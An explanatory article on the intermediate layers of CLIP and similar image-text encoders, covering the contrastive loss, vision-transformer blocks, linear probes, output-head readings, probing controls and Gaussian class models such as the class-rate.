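# What the intermediate layers of CLIP and similar image-text encoders represent

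## What happens inside CLIP between the input and the final embedding?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. The text encoder turns text into a vector of the same length. Training brings the vector of a picture close to that of a text describing it, so a program can match pictures with descriptions by comparing their vectors. CLIP is the best-known contrastive image-text encoder. Later models of the same type include SigLIP 2 from Google and Perception Encoder from Meta.

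The final embedding is the vector at the end of either network. The smaller of CLIP's image transformers processes a picture in 12 layers, each of which produces its own vectors. The final embedding is fairly easy to interpret because we can compare it with the embedding of a sentence, but there is no ready-made comparison of this kind for the earlier vectors.

### Two encoders and one loss

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They first tried training a network to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned to recognise the classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, three times more slowly than a much simpler baseline. So they gave CLIP the easier task of matching each image in a batch with its text.

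The score for a pair is the cosine similarity of the image vector $u$ and the text vector $v$:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Their lengths make no difference. A batch of three pairs gives a 3-by-3 matrix of similarities, here with invented numbers:

| | "a dog on a beach" | "a red bicycle" | "a bowl of soup" |
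|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of the dog | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Photo of the bicycle | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Photo of the soup | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

The correct pairs lie on the diagonal. CLIP multiplies every entry by a scale factor, which it learns in training and which Radford and colleagues capped at 100. The factor is 100 in the released models, according to the documentation of OpenAI's *CLIP* code, so the top row becomes 30, 27 and 20. A softmax then turns each row into probabilities by exponentiating each number and dividing by the sum of the results. The dog photo's own caption gets a probability of 95%.

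The loss also includes the columns, which compare each caption with every photo and can reveal errors that the rows miss. In the middle row, the bicycle photo matches its own caption with a probability above 99%, but in the middle column the bicycle caption matches its own photo with only 67%, because the soup photo scores 0.28 against that caption. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of all six correct probabilities, about 0.13 here, and nearly all of it comes from that one score. Training adjusts both encoders to reduce the loss. The real batches held 32,768 pairs, so the encoders had to distinguish each image's caption from 32,767 wrong ones.

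CLIP can use the same scores to classify images without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a text for each class, such as "A photo of a dog.", and picks the class whose text embedding is most similar to the image embedding. In an OpenAI example with the 100 classes of the CIFAR-100 data set, a CLIP model gives one picture 65% for "snake" and 12% for "turtle". The best model of Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images. They point out that the text embeddings serve as the weights of a linear classifier. Each class is therefore a direction in the shared space, which raises the question of whether earlier layers already represent "dog" along the same direction.

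### One image, block by block

CLIP's main image encoders are vision transformers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced this design for image classification. The smallest version in CLIP is ViT-B/32, where "B" means the base size and 32 is the side length of each patch in pixels.

The encoder cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into square patches of 32 by 32. With height $H$, width $W$ and patch side $P$, the number of patches is $HW/P^2$, which comes to 49. Each patch consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), which a learned linear map turns into a vector of 768 numbers called a patch token. One more vector, the class token, joins the patch tokens. It starts out the same for every image, so at that point it holds no information about the picture. The encoder then adds a learned position vector to every token to preserve the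 location of each patch.

The 50 tokens pass through 12 blocks. A block has an attention step, in which every token receives a weighted mix of information from all the tokens, and a feedforward step, in which a small two-layer network processes each token separately. Attention is thus the only route by which anything about the picture can reach the class token. If $Z^{l}$ stands for all the tokens after block $l$, the two updates are:

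$$\hat{Z}^{l} = Z^{l-1} + \mathrm{MSA}^{l}\big(\mathrm{LN}(Z^{l-1})\big)$$

$$Z^{l} = \hat{Z}^{l} + \mathrm{MLP}^{l}\big(\mathrm{LN}(\hat{Z}^{l})\big)$$

MSA is multi-head self-attention (the attention step), MLP is the feedforward step, and LN is layer normalisation. Layer normalisation gives each vector a standard mean and spread, then applies a learned scale and offset.

Both steps add their output to $Z$ rather than replacing it, and this running sum is called the residual stream. Whatever block 2 adds to a token is still there after block 12, unless a later step cancels it. Because the stream is a sum, one can also split the final embedding into contributions from single layers, as Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) do in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*.

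After the last block the encoder keeps only the class token, normalises it once more and multiplies it by a learned projection matrix, written $W$ here:

$$\text{final embedding} = W\,\mathrm{LN}\big(z^{L}_{\text{class}}\big)$$

Here $L$ is the number of blocks. Two versions of CLIP turn up again and again in research on its layers:

| | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 12 | 24 |
| Patches per image | 49 | 256 |
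| Numbers per token | 768 | 1,024 |
| Attention heads per block | 12 | 16 |
| Numbers in the final embedding | 512 | 768 |

"Layer 6", the output of the sixth block, is halfway through ViT-B/32 but only a quarter of the way through ViT-L/14.

The text encoder is also a transformer, but each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it. The final text embedding comes from the token that marks the end of the text. The ResNet versions of CLIP replace the image transformer with a convolutional network, which has no class token and pools its grid of features in a single attention layer at the end.

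### What the training loss leaves open

Every term in the loss is a similarity between two final embeddings, so training changes each block's weights only through their effect on those embeddings. This is a design choice, since the loss can also be applied to the output of an earlier block. *Unifying Contrastive and Generative Objectives for Visual Understanding and Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports results for the CLIP loss at different depths of a 12-layer encoder that also had to serve image generation. A linear classifier trained on the encoder's last layer got 66.6% of images right with the loss at layer 6, and 72.5% with the loss at layer 12.

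Some of what a standard CLIP encoder computes has no effect on the loss. The last block updates the patch tokens along with the class token, but the encoder then discards the patch tokens. In ViT-B/32, the projection reduces the normalised class token from 768 numbers to 512, so at least 256 independent directions of that token have no effect on the embedding.

The loss also doesn't determine what any single number in the residual stream stands for. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proved this for language models. If you rotate every vector in the residual stream by the same orthogonal matrix $Q$ and build the reverse rotation into the weights that take the stream as input, the network computes exactly the same function. The proof works because rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so rotating before normalising gives the same result as rotating after.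 The same algebra applies to the blocks of CLIP's image transformer. However, because the same rotation applies at every depth and to the final projection, it doesn't change how block 6 relates to the output.

That relation has to be tested by experiment. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, make the same point about vision transformers trained on class labels. Training projects only the last block's class token onto the classes, so other tokens may or may not fit that space. Many tokens did fit it in the models they tested. When they applied the output matrix to the patch tokens after the last block of a ViT-B/32, the correct class ranked first for 61% of them. CLIP learns from captions, so this result may not hold for it.

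### Present, output-aligned, used

The statement "CLIP has recognised the dog by block 6" can mean that information about the dog is present at that block, that this information is aligned with the output embedding, or that the model uses it. Each meaning has to be tested with a different experiment.

Information is present, or decodable, in a layer if a stated method can recover it from the layer's activations on images not used to fit that method. The usual method is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on one layer's frozen activations. Stating the method is essential because, as *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) argues, no layer can add information about the image that its input lacked. In the strict sense of information theory, the pixels already contain everything about the image that block 12 does, but a simple classifier can recover it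 more easily from deeper layers.

Information is output-aligned if it already has the form that the final embedding uses. One can test this by applying CLIP's final normalisation and projection to the block-6 vector and comparing the result with the text embeddings. Earlier work gives reason to expect a mismatch. *Cascade-CLIP* (2024) found that CLIP's middle-layer features differ so much from those of the last layer that mixing them in directly may break the match with text. In language models, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the representation drifts gradually with depth, which can make the output head decode earlier layers incorrectly.

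The model uses the information if its output depends on it. To test this, the experimenter has to intervene, for example by erasing the information at block 6, running the remaining blocks, and checking whether the final embedding moves away from the text embedding of "a photo of a dog".

The answers can differ, as a hypothetical example without normalisation shows. In it, the final projection maps one direction of the class token, *a*, to similarity with the text "a photo of a dog" and discards another direction, *b*. After block 6 of a ViT-B/32, the class token has the value 2 along one of these directions for dog photos and 0 for all other photos.

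| The "dog" signal after block 6 | Present | Output-aligned | Used |
|---|---|---|---|
| lies along *a* and stays there to the end | yes | yes | yes |
| lies along *b*; block 9 converts it into a value along *a* | yes | no | yes |
| lies along *b*; no later block responds to it | yes | no | no |
| lies along *a*; block 10 wipes out *a*, and block 11 works out "dog" afresh from the patch tokens | yes | yes | no |

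A linear probe at block 6 would score equally well in all four cases.

There is some evidence that models carry signals that no later block responds to. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes "leftover" information that later computation never accesses. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) deliberately created a similar case in language models. The training data gave a grammatical property the same value in every example, so the property could not help with the task, yet probes could still recover it from the models' representations. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, lists this among probing's main limitations. The probe and the model learn separately, and a good probe score does not show whether the model uses the property in its predictions. However, a model cannot rely on a property that its representations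 do not contain, so being extractable is a necessary but not sufficient condition for being used, as *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) puts it.

The claim that matters depends on one's purpose for the encoder. Explaining or correcting CLIP's decisions requires knowing what information the model uses, because editing information that is present but unused would not change those decisions.

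Early exit shortens the encoder by stopping at an intermediate block and classifying from its features. It can be enough for the relevant information to be present at that block, whether or not the later blocks would have used it. Presta, Stefanski and colleagues (2026) calculate in *T-GEMs* that stopping after the fifth block of ViT-B/32 saves about 52 million of the image encoder's 86 million parameters. If the information is not aligned with the output space, the features need an added mapping. *The Rescue Effect* (2026) describes an early-exit system with a separate learned projection for each exit, which maps that block's features into the space of the text embeddings.

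When another system reuses an image-text encoder, the last layer is not always the best source of features. Many language models that accept images get their visual input from an encoder of this kind, and *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) built 210 such systems to compare 70 vision encoders. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that the strongest features for tasks such as object detection and depth estimation were in intermediate layers of its contrastive model, at depths that varied by task. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) reports that in SigLIP 2, the accuracy of a linear probe on ImageNet rises from 12.8% at layer 0 to 86.3% at layer 26, while the quality of an image reconstructed from the features falls from 29.6 to 20.9 decibels. A system that has to draw pictures as well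 as recognise them may therefore be worse off using the last layer.

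## How is a layer tested for what class an image belongs to?

To find out whether a layer separates dogs from bicycles, researchers record its activations for many labelled images and try to predict the labels from the activations alone. Suppose the layer is block 6 of CLIP's ViT-B/32 and the images come from CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in 100 classes. The test then has six steps:

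1. Freeze the model, so that nothing in the test changes its weights.
2. Run every image through the model and record the output of block 6, which is 50 tokens of 768 numbers each.
3. Pool the tokens into one vector per image, for instance by keeping only the class token or by averaging the 49 patch tokens.
4. Fit a classifier that predicts the label from this vector, using the training images only.
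5. Measure how many of the test images it gets right.
6. Do the same for the other blocks and plot accuracy against depth.

The classifier usually has its own settings, such as a learning rate. Choosing them by test accuracy would inflate the result, so careful researchers set aside a third group of images, called validation images, to choose them. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, tested models that answer questions about simulated traffic scenes. At each layer they tried a range of learning rates, kept the one that did best on the validation images, repeated the process ten times and averaged the test accuracy. The test images always showed a town absent from the training images, so memorising streets would not have helped.

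They also corrected for chance, since 60% accuracy means more with five possible answers than with two. If $a$ is the accuracy and $c$ is the accuracy of guessing, the corrected score is

$$a'=\frac{a-c}{1-c}$$

with anything below chance set to 0. An accuracy of 60% becomes 0.5 with five classes and 0.2 with two.

### Linear probes, class means and neighbours

The usual classifier for step 4 is the linear probe. It multiplies the pooled vector $h$ by a matrix $A$, adds an offset $b$ and turns the results into class probabilities:

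$$p=\mathrm{softmax}(Ah+b)$$

In the CIFAR-100 example, $A$ has a row of 768 weights for each of the 100 classes, so the probe has 76,900 adjustable numbers including the offsets. Fitting minimises the average negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio applied such probes to image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They point out that the fitting problem is convex, so the fit cannot get stuck in a local minimum and a poor score is not the result of an unlucky starting point. They compare probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once.

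One of their networks was ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 16 residual blocks, trained on ImageNet. They averaged each feature channel over the whole image to keep the probes small.

| ResNet-50 block | Numbers per image after averaging | Probe error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 94% |
| 7 | 512 | 76% |
| 8 | 1,024 | 77% |
| 13 | 1,024 | 51% |
| 16 | 2,048 | 31% |

The error falls almost steadily with depth, although the training loss applied only to the network's final output. Some of the drop could occur because later layers have more features, and a probe with 2,048 inputs is more flexible than one with 256. But the error still drops by 26 points from block 8 to block 13, where the number of features stays the same. Vision transformers don't have this problem because each token has the same number of features after every block.

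A simpler classifier is the nearest class mean. It averages the training vectors of each class into a mean $\mu_c$ and assigns a new image to the class whose mean is closest. The squared distance expands to

$$\lVert h-\mu_c\rVert^2=\lVert h\rVert^2-2\,\mu_c\cdot h+\lVert\mu_c\rVert^2$$

The first term is the same for every class, so the closest mean is the one with the largest $\mu_c\cdot h-\tfrac12\lVert\mu_c\rVert^2$. The method is therefore also a linear classifier, with the class means as its weights. It needs no optimisation, but it ignores how features vary together. For example, one neuron might output the brightness of the picture, from 0 to 10, and another the brightness plus 1 if there is a dog. The class means differ only in the second neuron, whose value depends mostly on brightness, so the nearest mean is right only 55% of the time. A linear probe can subtract the first neuron's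 output from the second's and make no errors. Gaussian class models extend the nearest-mean method by also recording how much each neuron varies within a class.

Nearest neighbours keeps all the training vectors, finds the few most similar to the new one and takes a vote among their labels, without using class weights or means. This can work where linear methods fail. If a neuron is near −1 or +1 for dogs and near 0 for cats, no single threshold separates the two, but the neighbours of a dog photo are still dogs. A good nearest-neighbour score therefore shows that images of a class lie close together in small groups, which is weaker than showing that they lie on one side of a plane.

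### Reading a layer through the model's own output

These classifiers all learn from labelled images, so they may rely on directions that the model never turns into an output. An output-head reading avoids this by applying the model's own last step to an earlier layer. Vilas and colleagues worked this out for vision transformers trained on class labels. Such a model ends with a class matrix $E$, which has one row per class, and multiplies it by the class token from the last block. The highest result is the predicted class. Because tokens keep the same length throughout the model, the same multiplication works for any token $i$ after any block $b$:

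$$p_i^{b}=E\,x_i^{b}$$

The classes can then be sorted by their scores in $p_i^b$. The "class identifiability" of the token depends on where the correct class comes in this order, with the rank counted from 0:

$$r=1-\frac{\text{rank of the correct class}}{\text{number of classes}}$$

For a photo of a zebra and a model with 1,000 classes, $r$ is 1 if "zebra" has the highest score (rank 0). If three classes score higher, $r$ is 0.997, and if 100 do, it is still 0.9. A random order gives about 0.5 on average. A mean score of 0.9 is therefore well above chance, but a token can reach it without ever ranking the right class first.

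The mean score rose over the blocks in every model that Vilas and colleagues tested, for both class tokens and patch tokens. After the last block, the correct class ranked first for 67% of patch tokens in a ViT-B/16 and 73% in a ViT-L/16. In the ViT-B/32, 96% of images had at least one patch token for which the correct class ranked first, although the model classified only 82% of the images correctly. A better readout would not necessarily reach 96%, because nothing marks which of an image's 49 patch tokens is right.

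Patch tokens get this class information from one another. When the researchers blocked attention between patches in the ViT-B/32, the share of patch tokens for which the correct class ranked first fell from 61% to 0.12%. Blocking their attention to the class token made no difference. The correct class also ranked first for 56% of background tokens, compared with 72% of tokens on the object. So a token from a patch of grass may well carry information about the zebra standing on it.

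Vilas and colleagues then compared their method with linear probes. Following the set-up in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021), they fitted a separate probe for every token position and layer of the ViT-B/32, with ten training images per class. In some inner layers, the probes classified images better than the output-head reading did. To test whether the probe scores also identified the patches the model's decision depended on, the researchers removed patches in order of score and measured how fast accuracy changed. The probe scores did not significantly predict which patches mattered. Importance scores based on the class matrix did much better, and removing up to 60% of the least important patches left accuracy the same or improved it.

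This fits the distinction between information that is present and information the model uses, but the two sets of scores were not fully comparable. The probe scores measured how well each patch token encoded the class. The importance scores used a gradient to estimate how much the class token would move towards the correct class if it attended more to a given patch. Part of the difference may be due to the gradient rather than to the class matrix.

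CLIP has no class matrix, so the text embeddings of the class descriptions take its place. With $t_c$ as the text embedding for class $c$, the score of that class at block $l$ is

$$s_c^{\,l}=\cos\!\big(t_c,\;W\,\mathrm{LN}(z^{l}_{\text{class}})\big)$$

where $W$ and $\mathrm{LN}$ are CLIP's final projection and normalisation. At the last block this is ordinary zero-shot classification. The scores depend on the wording of the descriptions as well as on the image encoder. If accuracy is low at block 6, fitting a linear probe to the same vectors helps to tell whether the class information is missing there or just not output-aligned.

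### Class token, patches and places inside the block

A test that uses only the class token may make class information seem to appear later than it does. Before the first block, the class token holds nothing about the image, while the patch tokens already contain its colours. Raghu and colleagues compared the size of each update with the size of the token it was added to, in a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet. Relative to token size, the updates were larger for patch tokens than for the class token in the first half of the network, and smaller in the second half. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) likewise concluded that the class token collects information about the whole image mostly in the last layer. It also reports that single patch tokens from that layer were enough to classify 76% of the images on average.

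Averaging the patch tokens has a different drawback, since it discards their arrangement. If two tokens swap places, the average stays the same. Theodoridis and colleagues explain that a probe on averaged patches can find only what individual patch tokens encode linearly. To test for the direction a pedestrian was walking, they also averaged the left and right parts of the image separately and joined the two vectors. In some cases, especially when the pedestrian was close, this revealed spatial information that the full average had hidden. The loss is probably less serious for an object's class, which doesn't depend on where the object is in the image.

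There is also the question of which step inside the block to record. Most studies use the residual stream at the end of the block. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, compared it with seven other places. They fitted over 144,000 probes, nearly 90,000 of them on vision models and the rest on language models. The vision part covered 15 models and 18 data sets, or 270 pairs, and always averaged the patch tokens without the class token. For each pair they looked for the block and the place inside it with the highest test accuracy:

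| Place inside the block | Share of pairs in which it was best |
|---|---|
| Normalised input to attention | 6.3% |
| Output of attention | 7.4% |
| Residual stream after attention | 3.7% |
| Normalised input to the feedforward step | 9.3% |
| Feedforward hidden layer, before its nonlinear function | 0.4% |
| Feedforward hidden layer, after its nonlinear function | 64.8% |
| Output of the feedforward step | 2.2% |
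| Residual stream at the end of the block | 5.9% |

The feedforward activation, which performed best, is the inner layer of the small network in each block. In a base-size model, this network expands each token from 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function to each number, and then compresses the result back to 768. The compression is linear, so a linear probe could in principle read from the activation anything it can read from the feedforward output.

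A probe with four times as many inputs has an obvious advantage. To check whether size alone explained the result, Odonnat and colleagues probed the hidden layer before the nonlinear function, which also has 3,072 numbers. Those probes did worse than probes on the residual stream, so the count of numbers alone doesn't explain the result. However, those 3,072 numbers are all weighted sums of the same 768 inputs, plus constants, so they give a linear probe no real extra freedom. Probes may still do better after the nonlinear function partly because the activation there has more independent features.

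Choosing the best place by test accuracy also overstates how well that place performs. A model with 24 blocks has 192 places to choose from, and Odonnat and colleagues describe the resulting gains as upper bounds. A rule fixed in advance, which always uses the feedforward activation of the last block, beat the last block's output in 64% of the pairs. On the base-size ViT, however, it lowered average accuracy from 61.8% to 55.2%.

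The gain from the best place was larger on harder data sets. Odonnat and colleagues measured difficulty by the average error of the standard probe on the last block's output, and the rank correlation between difficulty and gain was 0.87. For a ViT with 307 million parameters, the gain was 1.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, and 7.3 points on a set of sketches. The limit on accuracy explains some of this difference, because a probe that already gets 99.7% of images right can gain at most 0.3 points. But they also found larger gains when they corrupted the CIFAR-10 test images more strongly, and the best place moved to earlier blocks.

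An earlier study from the same group, *Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues, 2026), used a single ViT with 86 million parameters and read the class token instead. On CIFAR-10 images with speckle noise, the feedforward activation reached 63.4% accuracy at its best depth, compared with 59.8% for the block output at its best depth. On clean images, the block output was more accurate, at 92.1% compared with 85.3%. Accuracy no longer dropped towards the last blocks when the researchers first trained the whole model on the data set being classified. A curve that peaks in the middle can therefore reflect a mismatch between the model's training data and the test images rather than a fixed property of the architecture.

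None of these vision models is a contrastive image-text encoder like CLIP. The ViT models learned from class labels, DINOv2 and DINOv3 from images alone, and AIMv2 by generating image patches and text. We therefore can't assume that the 64.8% figure holds for CLIP, although the reasons for checking more than one place in the block also apply to CLIP.

### Labels and regularisation

Most probes include a penalty on large weights, called regularisation, which makes it harder to fit accidents of the training images. With the common squared penalty, fitting a probe means minimising

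$$-\sum_i \log p(y_i\mid h_i)+\frac{1}{2C}\lVert A\rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is the label of image $i$, and a smaller $C$ means a stronger penalty. Odonnat and colleagues set $C$ to 1 for all their vision probes. The same $C$ can have quite different effects at different layers. If activations were ten times larger at block 11 than at block 3, the probe at block 11 could make the same predictions with weights a tenth of the size, and its penalty would be a hundredth as large.

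The remedy is to standardise the activations by subtracting each one's mean over the training images and dividing by its standard deviation. Theodoridis and colleagues did this after finding that the variances differed substantially between layers. Standardising doesn't change whether a linear classifier can separate the classes, but it makes the fits easier to compare. Even then, one value of $C$ may suit some layers better than others, so it is safer to choose $C$ separately for each layer, using validation images.

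Researchers can easily mistake the effects of training settings for differences between representations. Dosovitskiy and colleagues first found that their vision transformer performed very poorly when it classified images from averaged patch representations instead of the class token. The learning rate was the cause, and the two methods worked about equally well once each had a suitable rate.

The number of labelled images also matters. Flowers102, one of the data sets in the large probing study, has 1,020 training images, ten for each kind of flower, while the feedforward activation of a base-size model has 3,072 numbers per image. When there are more numbers than images, a linear probe can usually fit the training set perfectly whatever the labels are, so only accuracy on held-out images is informative. Alain and Bengio warned of this problem in convolutional networks, where an early layer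 can have several million features. They suggested keeping a random subset of the features or averaging them over the image.

### Controls

A probe's accuracy means little without a comparison. Two useful baselines are the same probe on raw pixels and on an untrained copy of the network. In Alain and Bengio's experiment with handwritten digits, a linear classifier had an error of 8% on the pixels, and 2% after the images had passed through a small convolutional network with random weights. A score of 98% on digits is therefore no evidence that the network has learned anything. For CLIP, the matching control is an image encoder with the same design and random weights, tested block by block with the same pooling and images.

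Randomly shuffling the labels among the images checks the probe itself. A probe trained on the shuffled labels should score at chance on the test set. A higher score suggests a leak, such as copies of the same photo in both the training and test sets. The probe's accuracy on the training set shows how much it can memorise.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed a more demanding version for language models. They wanted to know whether probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, read grammar from the activations or merely learned which tag goes with which word. So they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever that word occurred. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising words. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

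| Probe and layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer, layer 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

On layer 1 the two kinds of probe are almost equally accurate, but the one with a hidden layer is far better at memorising, so its score is weaker evidence about the activations. Layer 1 also has slightly higher accuracy than layer 2 but lower selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from layer 1, and that the probe uses it as a shortcut.

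For images, a control can use classes in place of the words in a vocabulary. If a probe separates animals from objects in CIFAR-100, for example, one could divide the 100 classes into two groups at random and fit the probe again. If it does just as well on the random groups, it may be recognising individual classes and learning which group each belongs to. Its success at separating animals from objects would then be no evidence of a general distinction between them.

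A control can also test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict success or failure from the internal states of language models. Success rates differed by position, so a probe could score well just by detecting the position. In one control, the researchers shuffled the labels only among states at the same position and trained the control probes with the same penalty as the real ones. All 50 real probes still did better than their controls. The background can be a similar shortcut in images. If most of the dogs in a data set are on grass, researchers can shuffle the labels separately among photos with grass and photos without it. A control probe can then use the grass as well as the real probe can, so any remaining advantage of the real probe must come from something else.

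Two papers criticise selectivity. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) supports the use of controls but objects that random tags produce a task unlike real language, one best solved by pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested the assumption that success on a control task depends on the probe alone. When the researchers replaced the trained language model with a random one, accuracy on the control task dropped substantially, so the representation matters too. This makes selectivity hard to compare between layers, because a high value may mean that a layer encodes the property well or that it has lost the details that make memorising possible. It is best to report accuracy on both the real task and the control task, along with the difference.

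Finally, the probes at every layer need the same training images and the same effort in choosing settings. This is easy to overlook when comparing a probe with CLIP's zero-shot classification, which uses no labelled images. If a probe at block 9, fitted to 50,000 labelled images, is more accurate than zero-shot classification at block 12, the advantage could come entirely from the labels. To learn whether block 9 is the better source of class information, one has to fit the same kind of probe to the same images at block 12.

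## How can the mean and variance of activations identify a class?

The nearest-class-mean method records the average activation of each neuron for each class, but not how much the activations vary around it. Suppose one neuron at block 6 of CLIP has a mean activation of 2 for dog photos and 0 for bicycle photos, and a new photo gives an activation of 1. This is equally far from both means, but the variances can still distinguish the classes. If the variance is 1 for dogs and 4 for bicycles, an activation of 1 is more typical of dogs, because the bicycle activations are spread more thinly over a wider range.

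### A bell curve for each neuron and class

A Gaussian class model turns this idea into a classifier. For every class $c$ and neuron $j$, it takes the mean $\mu_{cj}$ and variance $\sigma_{cj}^2$ of the activations over the training images and assumes that they follow a bell curve:

$$p(h_j\mid c)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma_{cj}^2}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(h_j-\mu_{cj})^2}{2\sigma_{cj}^2}\right)$$

In the example, the height of the curve at 1 is 0.24 for dogs and 0.18 for bicycles. To combine many neurons, the model multiplies their densities, which is the same as adding their logarithms. With the sign reversed and the constant $\tfrac12\ln 2\pi$ left out, the score of a class is

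$$S_c=\sum_j\left[\tfrac12\ln\sigma_{cj}^2+\frac{(h_j-\mu_{cj})^2}{2\sigma_{cj}^2}\right]$$

and the model picks the class with the lowest score. The second term measures how far the activation is from the class mean, relative to the spread of the class. The first term penalises a wide spread. Without it, a class with enormous variances would win for almost every image, because no activation would count as far from its mean.

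The method makes three assumptions:

- The activations of each neuron follow a bell curve within each class.
- Within a class, the neurons vary independently of one another.
- All classes are equally common.

The last assumption, that all classes are equally common, is the easiest to drop. Bayes' rule multiplies each density by the frequency of the class, so the correction is to subtract the logarithm of that frequency from $S_c$. This makes no difference on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have the same number of images in every class.

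The independence assumption is a bigger problem. Suppose one neuron makes "dog" three times as likely as "cat", and another makes "cat" five times as likely as "dog". Together they favour "cat" by 5 to 3. If we add an exact copy of the first neuron, the model counts the same evidence twice and favours "dog" by 9 to 5, although the copy contains no new information. Partial copies have a weaker effect, but a layer has hundreds of neurons, so it can add up. If a hundred nearly identical neurons each favour a class by only 1.1 to 1, the model's combined odds are almost 14,000 to 1.

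The result also depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the whole residual stream, with matching changes to the weights, doesn't change the encoder's output, but it mixes the neurons and so changes each one's mean and variance. A per-neuron Gaussian model at block 6 can therefore have different accuracies on two encoders that compute the same function.

The model can still identify the right class when an assumption is violated. For example, the earlier neuron is near −1 or +1 for dogs and near 0 for cats. A bell curve describes the dogs badly because it peaks at 0, where no dog occurs. But the fitted variance is about 1 for dogs and much smaller for cats, which is enough to tell them apart.

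### Flat and curved boundaries

Whether the boundary between two classes is flat depends on their variances. In the difference between the scores of classes $a$ and $b$, the square of each activation has the coefficient

$$\frac12\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_{bj}^2}-\frac{1}{\sigma_{aj}^2}\right)$$

If the classes share the same variance $\sigma_j^2$ for each neuron, this is 0 and only a weighted sum remains:

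$$S_b-S_a=\sum_j\frac{\mu_{aj}-\mu_{bj}}{\sigma_j^2}\,h_j+\text{constant}$$

A Gaussian classifier is linear if the classes share the same variances, and its weights come from the class means and those variances. If the variances differ between classes, the squared activation terms don't cancel when the classes are compared, so the boundary is curved.

The simplest case has one neuron with activation $x$ and two classes with the same mean. Class A has mean 0 and variance 1, and class B has mean 0 and variance 9. The scores are

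$$S_A=\frac{x^2}{2},\qquad S_B=\tfrac12\ln 9+\frac{x^2}{18}$$

They are equal when $x^2=\tfrac94\ln 3$, so the model picks A when $x$ is between about −1.57 and 1.57, and B otherwise. It is right 74% of the time if both classes are equally common.

A linear probe trained on the same neuron does no better than chance, because the activations are symmetric around 0 and the best weight is therefore 0. A single threshold set by hand at 1.57 classifies 62% of examples correctly, since it identifies the large positive values of B but not the large negative ones. Classifying by the nearest class mean also fails because the means are identical.

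Information can therefore be statistically decodable without being linearly decodable, meaning that a model of each class's distribution can recover it but a linear classifier cannot. Later blocks could still use it. If one hidden neuron in a feedforward step responds to large positive values of $x$ and another to large negative ones, a single threshold on the sum of their outputs separates B from A.

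But a per-neuron Gaussian model isn't always stronger than a linear probe. In the earlier example, two neurons both follow the brightness of the picture, and one of them has 1 added if there is a dog. A linear probe can subtract one from the other to detect the dog, but the per-neuron model treats them as independent and does no better than classifying by the nearest class mean.

The version with class-specific variances or covariances is called quadratic discriminant analysis. *CLIP-QDA* (2023) applies it to the similarity between CLIP's image embeddings and descriptions of concepts. For a set of cat and car photos, the distribution of similarity to "Pointy-eared" had two peaks, with cars at lower similarity and cats at higher. The method describes each class with its own Gaussian, but it uses the final embedding, not earlier layers.

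### The class-rate

Presta and colleagues apply class-specific variances to CLIP's intermediate blocks. They average all the tokens of an image, including the class token, so a block of ViT-B/32 gives 768 numbers per image. The variance of a neuron therefore describes how its average differs between images of a class, while differences between the patches of one image disappear. From these numbers they compute the class-rate:

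$$\mathcal R_c=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\log_2\sigma_{cj}^2+\frac{(h_j-\mu_{cj})^2}{2\sigma_{cj}^2}\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of neurons, and the predicted class is the one with the lowest class-rate. The idea comes from data compression, where an event of probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits to store, so less likely events take more bits. The class-rate is meant to measure how surprising the activations would be if the image belonged to class $c$.

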